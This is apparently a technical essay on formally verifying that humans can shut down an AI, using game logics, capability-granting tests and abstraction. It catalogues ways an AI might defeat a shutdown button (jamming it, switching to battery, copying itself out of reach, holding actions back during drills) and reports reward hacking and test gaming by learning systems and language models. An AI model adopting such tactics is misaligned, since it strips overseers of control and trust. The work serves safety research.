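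Independence needs the most care. Li and Ju describe a room with one chair and two people, each of whom can sit, though not at the same time. Whether one person's action is available depends on what the other does in the same step. An AI might interfere with a human in this way. Suppose it has an action "block", which locks the button so that the human cannot press it in that round:

| | AI works | AI pauses | AI blocks |
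|---|---|---|---|
| **Human presses** | off | off | impossible |
| **Human waits** | running | running | running |

In Li and Ju's logic, an action is available to an agent if it is compatible with at least one choice by the others, and its outcomes come only from compatible combinations. Pressing is compatible with "work" and "pause", and both combinations lead to "off", so ⟨⟨human⟩⟩ next off is true even though the AI can prevent the human from pressing by blocking. Blocking has only one possible outcome, "running", so ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩ next running is true in the same state.

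These claims cannot both be true in a concurrent game structure. Li and Ju drop the axiom that makes them incompatible. Their logic is consistent, but its ability claims mean only that the coalition can secure a goal if the others leave the necessary action available. Anyone who read the formula as a guarantee for the human would be badly misled, and adding "block" to the list would not reveal the mistake, because it leaves the outcomes of pressing unchanged.

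The standard definition avoids the error because it requires the modeller to fill the empty cell. The natural way to do this is to rename the human's action "try to press" and enter "running" under "block", which makes the guarantee false. Li and Ju object that people can always try, so every action becomes available and it no longer makes sense to say that two people cannot sit on one chair. That objection is reasonable for a general theory of action, but a human guarantee should rely on actions that are certain to be available, and attempts are closer to certain than successes. They also object that the result of two simultaneous attempts is often undetermined. A modeller can handle this by giving the AI two actions, one that blocks in time and one that blocks too late.

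Interference within a step is likely when an AI acts faster than a person, since a computer can carry out billions of operations while someone reaches for a button. The modeller can use very short rounds, so that pressing the button takes many rounds and the AI acts in each one. If the rounds are long, each AI action has to represent everything the AI might do before the press takes effect. Li and Ju's conditions can also be kept or dropped separately, which gives eight logics, as Chen and Ju explain. A modeller who wants cells with several outcomes can therefore drop determinism and keep independence.

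### Why careful thought may not complete the list

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues that for most real tasks even a diligent team could not think of everything an AI might do. He starts by defining a rich domain as one that has too many irregular possibilities for people to search for all the best strategies, and whose known rules do not let them prove that no strategy could bring about a given event. Tic-tac-toe on paper is not rich, but a chess match between two people in a room is, because a player could also annoy the opponent, bribe the referee or move a piece while nobody is looking.

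An agent is cognitively uncontainable if people cannot foresee all the strategies it might use, usually because it is more skilled than they are. As Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* explains, anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play at least as well as Deep Blue. But an agent that is less capable overall can also surprise people by searching options they find hard to explore.

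Under strong uncontainability, the agent relies on facts that people do not know, so they would not recognise its strategy as a good one even if they saw it. In Arbital's example, someone in the 11th century who wanted to cool a house could understand the idea of running river water over its surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner. No functional list from that century would include "switch on the air conditioner", and an interface list that contained the sketch would pair it with the wrong effect. But anyone at the time could have put "the house becomes cooler" on a list of effects.

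Yudkowsky's idea of the nearest unblocked strategy explains why repairing the list after each surprise may not work. If people block one undesirable strategy, an AI that chooses actions by their results tends to switch to a similar one that achieves the same result. He expects this when the domain is rich and the AI's goal does not fully capture what people want. For example, if engineers disable email after discovering that the AI can email itself to another server, the AI may next use a file-sharing service, and then a web form. An effect-level list covers all three routes with one column, whereas a functional list needs a new entry for each, and any guarantee proved before that entry was added was false.

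The argument's proponents acknowledge a limit to it. In a narrow formal game, people can examine every possibility, and even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. This holds as long as the player cannot act outside the game. Arbital imagines a program that uses its transistors as a radio, reaches the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. The example is fanciful, but it correctly shows that how narrow a game is depends on the machine and the room in which someone plays it.

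The best objection to the argument is that physics and computational hardness restrict every agent, however clever. No agent can turn lead into gold with chemical reagents. A processor without power cannot compute, and ten on/off signals carry at most ten bits per round. Some codes would take longer to break by trial and error than the universe has existed. If such limits exclude the dangerous effects, the modeller does not need to foresee the strategies.

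This is right, and it is the main reason to describe actions by their effects. But the limits differ in strength. The need for power is beyond reasonable doubt, but someone has to inspect a particular machine to establish that it has no battery. Claims of computational hardness usually assume that no fast method exists, and a better algorithm could refute that assumption. An agent may also obtain a key without breaking the code. Physics and mathematics also don't rule out ordinary means, such as persuading a technician to connect a cable.

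### What AI systems have found that their designers did not

An experiment at OpenAI shows how systems can find such options even with a tiny action list. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of one to three simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in an area with walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. The hiders received a reward of 1 while they were all out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. An agent could only move, grab an object or lock it in place.

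After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to get in. After 10 million more, the hiders learned to lock the ramps far away beforehand. The designers expected this to be the last stage. But after a total of 380 million games, the seekers began to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. The movement action pushed an agent even when it was not touching the ground, and grabbing tied the box to the agent, so an agent could move a box while standing on it. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building.

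The designers had a complete list of the interface's actions and a program that computed every transition, but they still did not foresee what those actions could achieve together. The experiment also supports the claim that narrow settings are containable, because Baker and colleagues think this environment is unlikely to produce more than the six stages of strategy they saw. But they reached that view after the search, and the agents exploited small inaccuracies in the simulated physics.

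Older cases come from evolutionary algorithms, which have no understanding of what they do. Lehman and colleagues published 32 anecdotes, chosen from 90 that researchers had submitted. A collection of memorable stories cannot show how often such things happen, but several bear directly on how people make lists:

- In a 1997 student tournament, programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One learned to place its mark extremely far away. Its opponents' programs enlarged their record of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and forfeited. The move was legal, and what the students had overlooked was its effect on a computer.
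- Researchers disabled a robot's gripper and expected that the arm would now only be able to push a box around. The algorithm found a way to hit the box that forced the gripper open, so that the arm could hold the box again.
- A system for repairing software scored programs by comparing their output with files that held the correct answers. One program deleted the files, after which it and its competitors all received perfect scores.
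- An algorithm playing the Atari game Q\*bert found an unknown bug that raised the record from about 24,000 points to nearly a million. Developers of the original game had not known about it either.

Recent studies measure such behaviour in language models, usually calling it "reward hacking", which means satisfying the formal test of success while defeating its purpose. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) adds actions to 21 text games by giving the players tools for reading and changing files. The researchers planted opportunities to cheat among the files: the solution to a puzzle, a bug in the game's code, the opponent's instructions, or a file whose contents the opponent would read. This extends each game in the sense used above, except that the researchers knew what each planted option was for.

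The researchers tested twelve models in runs of three consecutive games. On average, the models used a planted opportunity to cheat in 17.2 per cent of runs, with individual models ranging from 8.5 to 28.5 per cent. They exploited bugs in the code most often, at 34.8 per cent. In further experiments with five of the models, cheating generally became more common as the puzzles got harder, and explicitly forbidding it reduced the rate but did not eliminate it. Forbidding an action is therefore not a reason to remove it from the list. The figures do not measure how often models invent new ways to cheat, because the detection program recognised only the planted opportunities.

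Coding tasks leave more room for invention. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 30 programming tasks, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that checked whether those features worked together as the specification required. They passed nearly all the visible tests but often did much worse on the hidden ones. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden test scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up memorised answers to the visible tests.

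Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which probably overstates how much hacking occurred. A program can fail a combined test through an honest mistake, and weaker models had larger gaps. Program size also explained only about a fifth of the variation. Still, their explanation of the trend applies to action lists. As a system grows, the possible interactions between its parts multiply much faster than the parts. A modeller who considers the AI's actions one at a time can miss what they do in sequence, as happened with the boxes and ramps.

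*Coding or Cheating?*, published in November 2026, indicates that newer systems still behave this way. It reports that on hard programming problems, leading models tend to obtain the answer instead of working it out. Different models used similar sequences of commands, so the researchers could classify the sequences. This helps anyone compiling a list of known tricks, because a trick found in one model is worth checking for in others. But the next system may use a trick that isn't in the classification.

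### Writing the list for the shutdown model

A modeller can use all three levels for different purposes. Effects go into the model, because only effects cover strategies nobody has thought of. The interface helps establish which effects are possible. Functional names such as "leave" give examples, though not a complete list, of what a column might mean in practice.

For the shutdown button, the modeller would begin by defining the AI as every running copy together with the software that acts on its requests. The human's action would be "try to press". The modeller then has to give a reason for excluding each of the six columns that defeat the button:

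- In three of them, the system keeps running after the human presses. To exclude these, an engineer could show that the button cuts the power through a switch that no software controls, and that the machine has no battery.
- In the other three, the system is out of reach after the human presses. To exclude these, the engineer would have to show that no copy can leave before the power fails and that none has left already, which means checking network connections, wireless hardware, removable storage and the people with access to the room.

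A modeler's failure to think of a way is not a reason of this kind, and neither is the fact that the AI has never tried.

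## Testing a guarantee by granting the AI more actions

A modeller's reason for leaving an AI action out may turn out to be wrong. A stress test shows how much a guarantee depends on such omissions. It has four steps:

1. Propose an AI action that the model omits, and decide where it leads against each human action.
2. Add it to the AI's listed actions.
3. Check the guarantee again.
4. Repeat this with other candidates and with combinations of them, and record the smallest addition that breaks the guarantee.

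By the monotonicity result, an addition that breaks a human guarantee still breaks it when the AI receives further actions, so larger additions that contain it don't need to be recorded separately.

Testing candidates one at a time can miss a failure. Suppose the human can either press the button, which tells the software to stop, or cut the mains power. "Work" is the only listed AI action, and the modeller has thought of three candidates:

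| | AI works | AI jams the button | AI runs on a battery | AI leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human presses** | off | running | off | out of reach |
| **Human cuts the power** | off | off | running | out of reach |
| **Human waits** | running | running | running | out of reach |

The human can still secure "off" by cutting the power if the AI can only jam the button, or by pressing the button if the AI can only switch to a battery. If the AI can do either, no single human action secures "off", as in the game with two power lines. "Leave" breaks the guarantee on its own, but an engineer who rules it out still has to consider jamming and the battery together.

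### A logic for granting and revoking actions

The test can be written as a formula. Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann (2026), in *I Would If I Could*, present ATL with Dynamic Actions (ATL-D), in which a formula can change what agents are able to do and then state what holds in the changed model. It adds three constructions to ATL:

- has(a, α) means that agent a has action α in the current state;
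- [π]⁺φ means that φ is true after the granting update π;
- [π]⁻φ means that φ is true after the revoking update π.

An update is a list of entries of the form "condition : action → agents". Each entry applies in every state where its condition is true.

The models differ from ordinary concurrent game structures in one respect. The transition function gives a next state for every combination of actions, including combinations that contain an action some agent does not have. Transitions of that kind are disabled. A granting update keeps the states, the labelling and the transition function, and changes only the sets of available actions:

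d′(a, q) = d(a, q) ∪ {α : some entry grants α to a under a condition that is true in q}

The old model determines which conditions are true, and all entries take effect at once. The formula [π]⁺φ is true in a state of the old model exactly when φ is true in the same state of the new one. A revoking update removes the set of actions instead of adding it, except that an agent who would have no actions left keeps all of its actions.

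Galimullin and colleagues had helpful robots in mind. In their main example, two robots carry an oxygen tank around a circle made up of a salon, a warm balcony and a patient's room. The tank moves only when both go the same way, and one robot can only go left, so they have to cross the balcony to reach the patient. Granting that robot the action "right" lets them deliver the tank in one step. Then revoking the other robot's "left" everywhere outside the patient's room prevents the tank from reaching the balcony before the patient has received it. A designer can use the logic this way to find out which actions a robot lacks. The stress test uses the same update to examine actions that an AI might turn out to have.

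### The shutdown test as a formula

In the original shutdown model, the AI can work or pause. To test the guarantee against "leave", the modeller first writes the column for "leave" into the transition function, with "out of reach" in both rows, but keeps the action out of d(AI, running). The test is then:

[running : leave → AI]⁺ ⟨⟨human⟩⟩ next off

To evaluate the formula in "running", the model checker finds the states where the condition holds, and "running" is the only one. The checker adds "leave" to the AI's actions there, which produces the same three-action model as before. The ability claim is false in that model, so the whole formula is false and the guarantee fails the test.

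The condition lets the modeller test an action in some states and not in others. Suppose a stopped system could restart itself and leave, so that "leave" leads from "off" to "out of reach". Granting this action only in "off" leaves ⟨⟨human⟩⟩ next off true in "running". But the human can no longer bring about a state in which they can guarantee that the system stays off, so the formula [off : leave → AI]⁺ ⟨⟨human⟩⟩ next ⟨⟨human⟩⟩ always off is false in "running", although it would be true without the grant.

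### The cost of checking and searching

Model checking ATL-D is P-complete, as it is for ATL. A computer can do it in time polynomial in the size of the model and the formula, and it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. The checker builds each updated model that the formula requires and runs the usual Pre computation on it. The size of the model includes the disabled transitions, so each one adds to the checking time even before anyone grants it.

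The bounded update existence problem is to decide, given a model, a state, a goal formula and a number n, whether some sequence of updates of size at most n makes the goal true in that state. Galimullin and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete, so a computer can check a proposed update quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Their proof encodes 3SAT, the problem of making variables true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Granting one of two actions in a state sets a variable to true or false, and a suitable update exists exactly when all the clauses can be satisfied together.

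To look for an addition that breaks a guarantee, the modeller makes the failure of the guarantee the goal. For the shutdown button, the goal is "not ⟨⟨human⟩⟩ next off". The modeller has to exclude updates that revoke actions, because otherwise revoking "press" from the human would be a valid but useless answer to the search.

The test must also grant new actions only to the AI. Extra human actions cannot break a plain human guarantee, but they can hide the fact that the AI's new actions would break it. If an update gives both agents a new action, the AI may gain a way around the button while the human gains a new way to stop the system. The guarantee would then pass the test because of an ability the real human may not have.

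When only the AI receives new actions, the modeller can grant all the candidate actions at once and check the guarantee a single time. If the guarantee still holds, then by monotonicity it holds for every combination of the candidates. This shortcut can fail for formulas with nested ability claims, because adding actions can make some of these formulas true and then false again.

If the guarantee fails, the modeller can remove the candidates one at a time, restoring a candidate only if the guarantee holds without it. This takes one check per candidate and ends with a set in which every action is needed to break the guarantee, though a smaller set may also break it. In the mains switch example, a modeller who removes "leave" first ends up with the other two actions and misses that "leave" alone breaks the guarantee.

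Finding the fewest added actions that break a guarantee is hard, even when the guarantee covers only one step. Each candidate action defeats some of the human's ways to secure the goal, and the guarantee fails when the granted actions together defeat all of them. Finding the smallest such set of actions is the set cover problem, and deciding whether a given number is enough is NP-complete. If the model is small, a computer can try all of the roughly one million combinations of 20 candidates. With 100 candidates, it can try all 166,750 combinations of up to three.

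The size of the smallest addition that breaks the guarantee does not measure safety. ATL-D's search problem limits the size of the written update, so a grant with a complicated condition counts as larger than one with a simple condition. A modeller can count granted actions instead, but neither number reflects how likely the AI is to have those actions. A single mistake by the engineers may also give the AI several actions at once. For example, administrator access to the power controls might let it both jam the button and switch to a battery.

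### Why only foreseen actions can be tested

ATL-D has a finite, fixed set of actions, and the transition function has to cover all of them from the start. Galimullin and colleagues acknowledge that they assume all possible actions are "specified in advance", and they defer adding new ones to future research. An update can enable "leave" only because the modeller has already thought of leaving and worked out where it leads. No ATL-D formula can test an action that nobody has thought of.

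The test is still useful when it is unclear whether the AI can take a candidate action. For example, an engineer may believe that the machine has no wireless hardware but want to know whether the guarantee would hold if it did. If the guarantee fails, the engineer knows that it depends on this belief and needs to inspect the machine. If the guarantee holds for every candidate, it covers a longer list of AI actions than before, but the list may still be incomplete.

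Treating all nine possible columns of the shutdown model as candidates would not solve this problem. The modeller already knows that six of them break the guarantee, and cannot learn from the test which of those six a real AI could produce.

### Changing outcomes, states and routes

A model can also be wrong about the effects of a listed action, as when the AI's ordinary work includes replacing the software behind the button. Granting actions does not test for this. A different logic does, the Logic for ATL Model Building (LAMB), which Galimullin, Mittelmann and colleagues (2025), in *Changing the Rules of the Game*, developed. Its formulas can make three kinds of change:

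- give a proposition a new truth value in a named state;
- redirect the transition for one combination of actions in one state;
- add a new state, in which every proposition is false and every transition leads back to the same state.

To test the faulty assumption about work, the modeller redirects the transition for "press" and "work" from "off" to "running", and the guarantee fails. The modeller could also add a state in which the AI controls the button and redirect the transition there. The human cannot leave a newly added state, so the modeller has to redirect more transitions if recovery is possible. Again, model checking is P-complete, and deciding whether a change of limited size achieves a goal is NP-complete.

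LAMB cannot grant or revoke actions, because every agent has the same fixed set of actions in every state. A modeller can work around this by including a spare AI action that starts as a copy of "work". The human then needs a third action too, which can be a second copy of "wait". The AI's spare action doesn't affect any ability claim until someone redirects its transitions. A program can then search for redirections that break the guarantee, so the modeller doesn't have to think of a guarantee-breaking action in advance.

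But the result of this search is predictable, because a one-step guarantee breaks once each human action that secures the goal has one bad outcome in its row. This takes one redirection in the original shutdown model and two when the human can also cut the power. This number is how many separate ways the human has to secure "off", and it doesn't measure whether a real AI could interfere with them. The modeller also has to forbid the program from changing the propositions, or it could break the guarantee by making "off" false in the state "off".

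In sabotage games, the opponent removes routes instead of gaining actions. *Strategies in Sabotage Games* (Gierasimczuk and Thoft, 2026) uses ATL\* to express a version in which a runner moves along the edges of a graph towards a goal, and after each move a demon deletes one edge anywhere in the graph. If there is at most one edge from any point to another, the demon can always stop a runner who starts more than one step from the goal by waiting until she is one step away and then deleting the edge from there to the goal. If the human is the runner and "off" is the goal, a shutdown procedure with several steps fails against an AI that can disable any one step between the human's moves, however many routes the procedure offers. Several independent ways to take the final step make this harder for the AI.

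Gierasimczuk and Thoft also look for the fewest deletions the demon needs to cut the runner off. In one of their graphs, deleting two edges would isolate a runner who stood still, but the demon needs three because the runner moves between deletions. In another variant, a third player, the angel, adds edges.

In *On Angels and Demons*, Catta, Galimullin and Mittelmann (2026) give each edge a weight and limit the total weight of the edges a player can change in a round. They point out that the angel can be malevolent if it adds edges to undesirable states, which resembles an AI acquiring new options while the system is running. Checking formulas about such strategies is PSPACE-complete, and so probably much harder than checking ATL-D. For the shutdown button, giving the AI all the candidate actions from the start is both a simpler and a more cautious test. If a human guarantee holds in that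 test, it also holds when the AI acquires the actions along the way, because the AI never has an option that it lacked in the test. The angel and demon both work with a fixed set of states, so these games do not add effects that the states cannot express.

### Players who do not know all the moves

Economists and computer scientists have studied games in which some players do not know every available move. Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, start with a game in which player A can end play, so that both players get 1, or pass the turn to player B. B then chooses between one action that gives A 2 and B 3, and another that gives A 0 and B 2. If A knows about both actions, she passes, because B will prefer 3 to 2. If she is unaware of the first action, she expects to get 0 from passing, so she ends the game. To describe this, Halpern and Rêgo use several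 game trees: one for the modeller, and one for each game that some player might believe is the real one.

A player may also suspect that an opponent has a move she cannot identify. Halpern and Rêgo represent this suspicion as a virtual move in her version of the game. In their example, one side in a war believes that the enemy has some new technology but doesn't know what it is, which may encourage that side to seek peace. The suspicion may be false, and the player's view of what would follow the move may be wrong or incomplete. If she has no idea what would follow, she can estimate how good or bad the result would be for her, as a chess program does with a position it cannot analyse further.

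Halpern and Rêgo assume that the modeller knows every move, so the modeller's own tree contains no virtual moves. Someone testing a shutdown guarantee lacks this knowledge, as the unaware player does.

Players can sometimes learn of a move they were unaware of by seeing it played. In an example from *Self-Confirming Games* (Schipper, 2017), a principal can do a job herself or delegate it to an agent, who she thinks has two possible actions. Delegating looks better to her whichever of the two he takes, so she delegates. But the agent has a third action, which gives him 10 and her nothing, and he takes it. Now that she knows about this action, she will do the job herself next time.

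Human operators might discover an AI's unlisted actions in the same way and add them to the model. But the principal loses only one round, whereas an AI that gets out of the operators' reach stays there. The operators would learn of the action too late to preserve the guarantee for that system, though the discovery could help with the next one.

Players may never discover some actions. *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (Schipper, 2021) extends the example by giving the principal an additional action, which is available only after the agent makes a particular choice. The agent does not know about this action, and another choice looks better to him, so he never makes the one that would reveal it. Both players would gain if he knew, but the principal has no way to tell him within the game. Schipper calls a game self-confirming when no player discovers anything new by playing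 it.

A long record of uneventful operation may be of this kind. If an AI would leave only when someone tries to switch it off, and nobody tries, the record contains no sign that it can leave. Regular shutdown drills would help, but an AI might hold an action back during a drill to use it later. Schipper's model excludes this possibility because his players consider only their payoff in the current game.

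Schipper also discusses placeholders for unknown actions, which work much like virtual moves. In one example, a player suspects that his partner can do "something" and perhaps "another thing". This suspicion gives him a reason to try a choice he would otherwise avoid, and by trying it he discovers that both placeholders stand for the same real action. We therefore can't estimate how many actions are missing by counting placeholders. Schipper takes the value of what follows a placeholder as given and offers no theory of how a player should evaluate it.

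In the shutdown model, a virtual move would be a further column:

| | AI works | AI pauses | AI does something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human presses** | off | off | ? |
| **Human waits** | running | running | ? |

The new column shows that the list of actions may be incomplete and gives the modeller a place to state assumptions about unknown actions. It does not supply their outcomes, and the truth of ⟨⟨human⟩⟩ next off depends on the upper question mark. Estimating how bad the result would be does not settle this, because an ability claim is about states, not payoffs. If the modeller guesses a state for each cell, "something else" becomes one more candidate action. If the modeller allows all three states in each cell, the guarantee fails, as it does with all nine columns listed, and the modeller again needs grounds for excluding some outcomes.

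## Abstraction: grouping known actions and states soundly

The question marks in the last table stood for missing facts. Even when a modeller knows every action and outcome, for instance because the AI runs inside a simulator whose code computes the next state, the model may be too large for a model checker or have infinitely many states. The usual remedy is an abstraction, a smaller model in which one state or action stands for many. An abstraction method is sound if whatever a model checker proves about the small model is also true of the large one.

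Suppose the AI has to sort a million files, and a detailed model records how many it has sorted. This model has 1,000,001 running states, one for each count from zero to a million, plus "off" and "out of reach". In each round the human presses the button or waits, and the AI sorts between 0 and 100 files, which gives about 202 million transitions. Pressing leads to "off" from every running state, so the count doesn't affect shutdown. The original model with three states and twelve transitions should be enough, but a modeller needs a way to justify using it in place of the detailed one.

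### Alternating simulation

In 1998, Alur, Henzinger, Kupferman and Vardi defined a relation between models called alternating simulation. They used an older kind of game model in which, as *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* explains, each agent chooses a set of next states, and the chosen sets must have exactly one state in common. *Faster Algorithms for Alternating Refinement Relations* (Chatterjee, Chaubal and Kamath, 2012) states the definition for models with named actions, a form that suits concurrent game structures.

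The modeller pairs states of the small model with states of the large one. The pairing is an alternating simulation for the human if every pair, consisting of a small state w and a large state w′, meets two conditions:

1. The same propositions are true in w and w′.
2. **For every** human action a in w **there is** a human action a′ in w′ such that, **for every** AI action b′ in w′, **there is** an AI action b in w for which the two next states again form a pair.

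In the file example, the modeller pairs every running state of the large model with "running", and pairs "off" and "out of reach" with the states of the same name. If a is "press" in the small model, a′ can be "press" in the large model. If the AI sorts 37 files, b can be "work", because both models move to "off". If the human waits instead, the large model moves to another running state and the small one stays in "running", and these states are also paired. "Pause" matches the AI action of sorting no files. The other states are easy to check, so the pairing is an alternating simulation.

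The first half of condition 2 prevents the small model from giving the human a power that the large one lacks. If someone added a human action "recall" to the small model, leading from "out of reach" back to "running", no human action in the large model would match it, and the check would fail. The second half ensures that the small model covers every effect of the AI. Suppose that in the large model the AI can disable the button once it has sorted 900,000 files. Pressing the button then leads to a running state, but in the small model pressing leads to "off" whichever of its two actions the AI takes. The check fails until the modeller adds a column in which pressing leads to "running".

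Mismatches in the other direction are harmless, so the small model may omit some of the human's actions and may give the AI effects that it never has in the large model. The earlier result about adding AI actions is the special case in which both models have the same states and each state is paired with itself.

A human guarantee carries over from the small model to the large one because the human can follow the small model during play. In each round, they look up the action a that their strategy selects in the small model and play the matching a′ in the large one. Whatever the AI does, the next large state is paired with a small state that the strategy allows for, so the human can continue from there. Paired states agree on the propositions, so a goal that the strategy maintains at every step or eventually reaches in the small model is also maintained or reached in the large one.

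Positive formulas carry over from the small model to the large one. For the human, these are built from propositions and their negations using "and", "or" and ability claims whose coalition is the human. One example is ⟨⟨human⟩⟩ always ⟨⟨human⟩⟩ eventually off. A formula that negates a human ability claim, or includes an ability claim for the AI, may be true in the small model and false in the large one.

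A computer can find the largest alternating simulation between two models in polynomial time. If n is the number of states and m the size of the transition relation, the 1998 method takes time proportional to (n·m)², and Chatterjee and colleagues reduced this to m². For 1,000 states and 10,000 transitions, that means about 10⁸ steps instead of 10¹⁴, ignoring constant factors. But both methods have to examine the whole large model, which is impossible if it is infinite. In practice, people construct the small model by a fixed rule and prove once that the rule always gives a sound result.

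### Why a failed guarantee may still be true

The detailed model could also record whether the cable between the button and the machine is connected, which would give it about two million running states. Pressing the button leads to "off" if the cable is connected and has no effect otherwise, and nothing in the model changes the cable. If the modeller still represents all the running states by "running", the small model needs another AI column, in which pressing leads back to "running", to cover the states with a disconnected cable. This gives the AI a choice it doesn't have in the detailed model, where it can't control the cable, but the error is on the cautious side.

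With that column, ⟨⟨human⟩⟩ next off is false in the small model, but in the detailed model it is true in the million or so states where the cable is connected. The failure in the small model therefore doesn't disprove the formula in the detailed one, since it may reflect a real weakness or only the modeller's decision to merge the states.

Any abstraction that understates what the human can do and overstates what the AI can do can show that the human has a strategy, but not that they lack one. Showing that they lack one requires a model that overstates the human's abilities and understates the AI's. If the human has no strategy in that model, they have none in the detailed model either. Formulas that nest the abilities of both sides need both approximations at once. *Three-Valued Abstractions of Games* (de Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan, 2004) mentions security protocols as an application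 that needs such formulas.

### May and must transitions

Their solution is to put both approximations into one model by using two kinds of transition between groups of states:

- A **may-transition** leads from one group to another if **at least one** detailed state in the first group has a transition to some state in the second.
- A **must-transition** leads from one group to another if **every** detailed state in the first group has a transition to some state in the second.

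May-transitions overapproximate what can happen, and must-transitions underapproximate it. De Alfaro and colleagues developed this approach for turn-based games and note that their ideas do not apply directly to simultaneous moves. *An abstraction-refinement framework for multi-agent systems* (Ball and Kupferman, 2006) removed this restriction with models in which every agent has some transitions that overapproximate its power and others that underapproximate it.

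Belardinelli, Ferrando and Malvone (2022), in *An Abstraction-refinement Framework for Verifying Strategic Properties in Multi-agent Systems*, define the two kinds of transition directly for concurrent game structures, with a separate entry for each combination of actions. An action counts as a must-action if it is part of some combination with a must-transition, and as a may-action if it is part of one with a may-transition. A proposition is true in a group if it is true in all the group's states, false if it is false in all of them, and otherwise unknown. A one-step human guarantee then has one of three verdicts:

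- **True**, if the human has a must-action such that the goal is true in every group that a may-transition can lead to, whichever may-action the AI takes.
- **False**, if for each of the human's may-actions the AI has a must-action with a must-transition to a group where the goal is false.
- **Unknown** in all other cases.

The first rule may understate what the human can do and overstate what the AI can do, and the second does the reverse. Claims about many steps work the same way, with strategies in place of single actions. Belardinelli and colleagues prove that a verdict of true or false also holds in the detailed model. A verdict of unknown does not determine the detailed model's answer.

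De Alfaro and colleagues prove that in turn-based games, for a large class of goals, exactly one of three things holds: one side certainly has a winning strategy, the other side certainly has one, or each side may have one. The third case is the unknown verdict, which a more detailed model could settle either way.

### Merging two states and splitting them again

In the cable example, let "running" be the group of all two million running states. The AI's choice makes no difference to which group comes next, so the table can leave it out:

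| From "running" | May lead to | Must lead to |
|---|---|---|
| **Human presses** | off, running | no single group |
| **Human waits** | running | running |

Pressing leads to "off" from some states in the group but not from others, so it has no must-transition. The verdict on ⟨⟨human⟩⟩ next off is "unknown", which is right for a group containing both kinds of state. It can't be "true" because pressing may lead to "running" and waiting certainly does, and it can't be "false" because no must-transition shows that pressing fails.

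To settle the question, the modeller splits the group according to the cable. Each transition is now both a may-transition and a must-transition:

| From | Human presses | Human waits | Verdict on ⟨⟨human⟩⟩ next off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **running, connected** | off | running, connected | true |
| **running, disconnected** | running, disconnected | running, disconnected | false |

If the system starts with the cable connected, the guarantee holds in the detailed model for any number of files. The check needed four groups, including "off" and "out of reach", instead of two million states. This cycle of checking, finding the group that caused an unknown verdict, and splitting it is called abstraction refinement.

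If each must-transition leads to a single group, the abstraction can fail to establish something that is true of every state. Suppose pressing with the cable disconnected sets off an alarm while the system keeps running. The human can then secure "off or alarm" from every running state. But pressing has no must-transition to any one group, so it doesn't count as a must-action, and the verdict is unknown. De Alfaro and colleagues avoid this problem by letting a must-transition lead to a set of groups, here "off" and "alarm". Whoever uses such a transition has to show that the goal holds in every group in the set. They prove that, with this change, no other abstraction based on the same grouping can be more precise.

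When must-transitions can lead only to single groups, refining the model can also turn a definite verdict into an unknown one. Suppose the system has a starting phase, and every starting state leads to a running state whatever the agents do. The cable is connected in some of these running states and disconnected in others. While "running" is one group, there is a must-transition to it, and the claim that the human can secure "off" in the next step is false in the starting phase. If the modeller splits "running" by whether the cable is connected, neither half is certain to come next, so there is no must-transition to either and the verdict changes from false to unknown.

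*Input-based Framework for Three-valued Abstraction Refinement* (Onderka, 2024) identifies this problem in earlier methods. Transitions to sets of groups would solve it, but the number of sets can grow exponentially. Onderka's method splits the inputs that cause a difference instead of the resulting states. In the example, if a technician decides during the starting phase whether to connect the cable, the method treats "connect" and "leave disconnected" as separate inputs. Both certainly exist in the detailed model, so no known verdict can become unknown. Onderka proves this and implements the method in machine-check, an open-source tool for verifying digital systems. The tool can check, for example, whether some sequence of inputs always leads back to a known starting state. It does not divide the inputs between competing agents, so it cannot yet check ability claims.

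### From infinitely many states or actions to finitely many

Grouping can also make an infinite model finite. *Agent-based Abstractions for Verifying Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Imperfect Information* (Belardinelli and Lomuscio, 2017) describes a controller that lets two trains into a tunnel one at a time. The controller counts how often each train has entered, and when both are waiting it admits the one with the lower count. The counts have no upper limit, so the controller has infinitely many states.

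The controller's decisions and the claims that Belardinelli and Lomuscio want to check depend only on which count is larger. They therefore replace the two counts with three cases, in which the first count is lower than, equal to or higher than the second. Each of the two trains can be away, waiting or in the tunnel. The controller also has a signal with two values and a queue with three, so the abstraction has 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 162 states.

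Grouping states this way leaves some uncertainty about what happens next. When the train with the lower count enters, its count rises by one and may then equal the other or still be below it, so the abstraction has a may-transition for each case. When a train enters from equal counts, its count always becomes the higher one, which gives a must-transition.

Here, people chose the three cases by looking at the controller's rules. *Agent-based Refinement for Predicate Abstraction of Multi-Agent Systems*, by Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Michaliszyn, automates part of this choice. When a verdict is unknown, their procedure finds a state responsible for it and derives new distinctions. They demonstrate the procedure on an auction with infinitely many states.

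Belardinelli and Lomuscio keep the agents' actions as they are, and each agent has only finitely many. Cohen, Dam and colleagues, in *Abstraction in model checking multi-agent systems*, group each agent's actions as well as its states, though their result covers claims about time and knowledge, not ability. For human guarantees, grouping the AI's actions is simple if the model has finitely many states and human actions. Suppose that the AI can draw any current between 0 and 20 amperes, and that above 16 a fuse blows and the system stops. There are infinitely many currents but only two columns:

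| | AI draws up to 16 amperes | AI draws more than 16 amperes |
|---|---|---|
| **Human presses** | off | off |
| **Human waits** | running | off |

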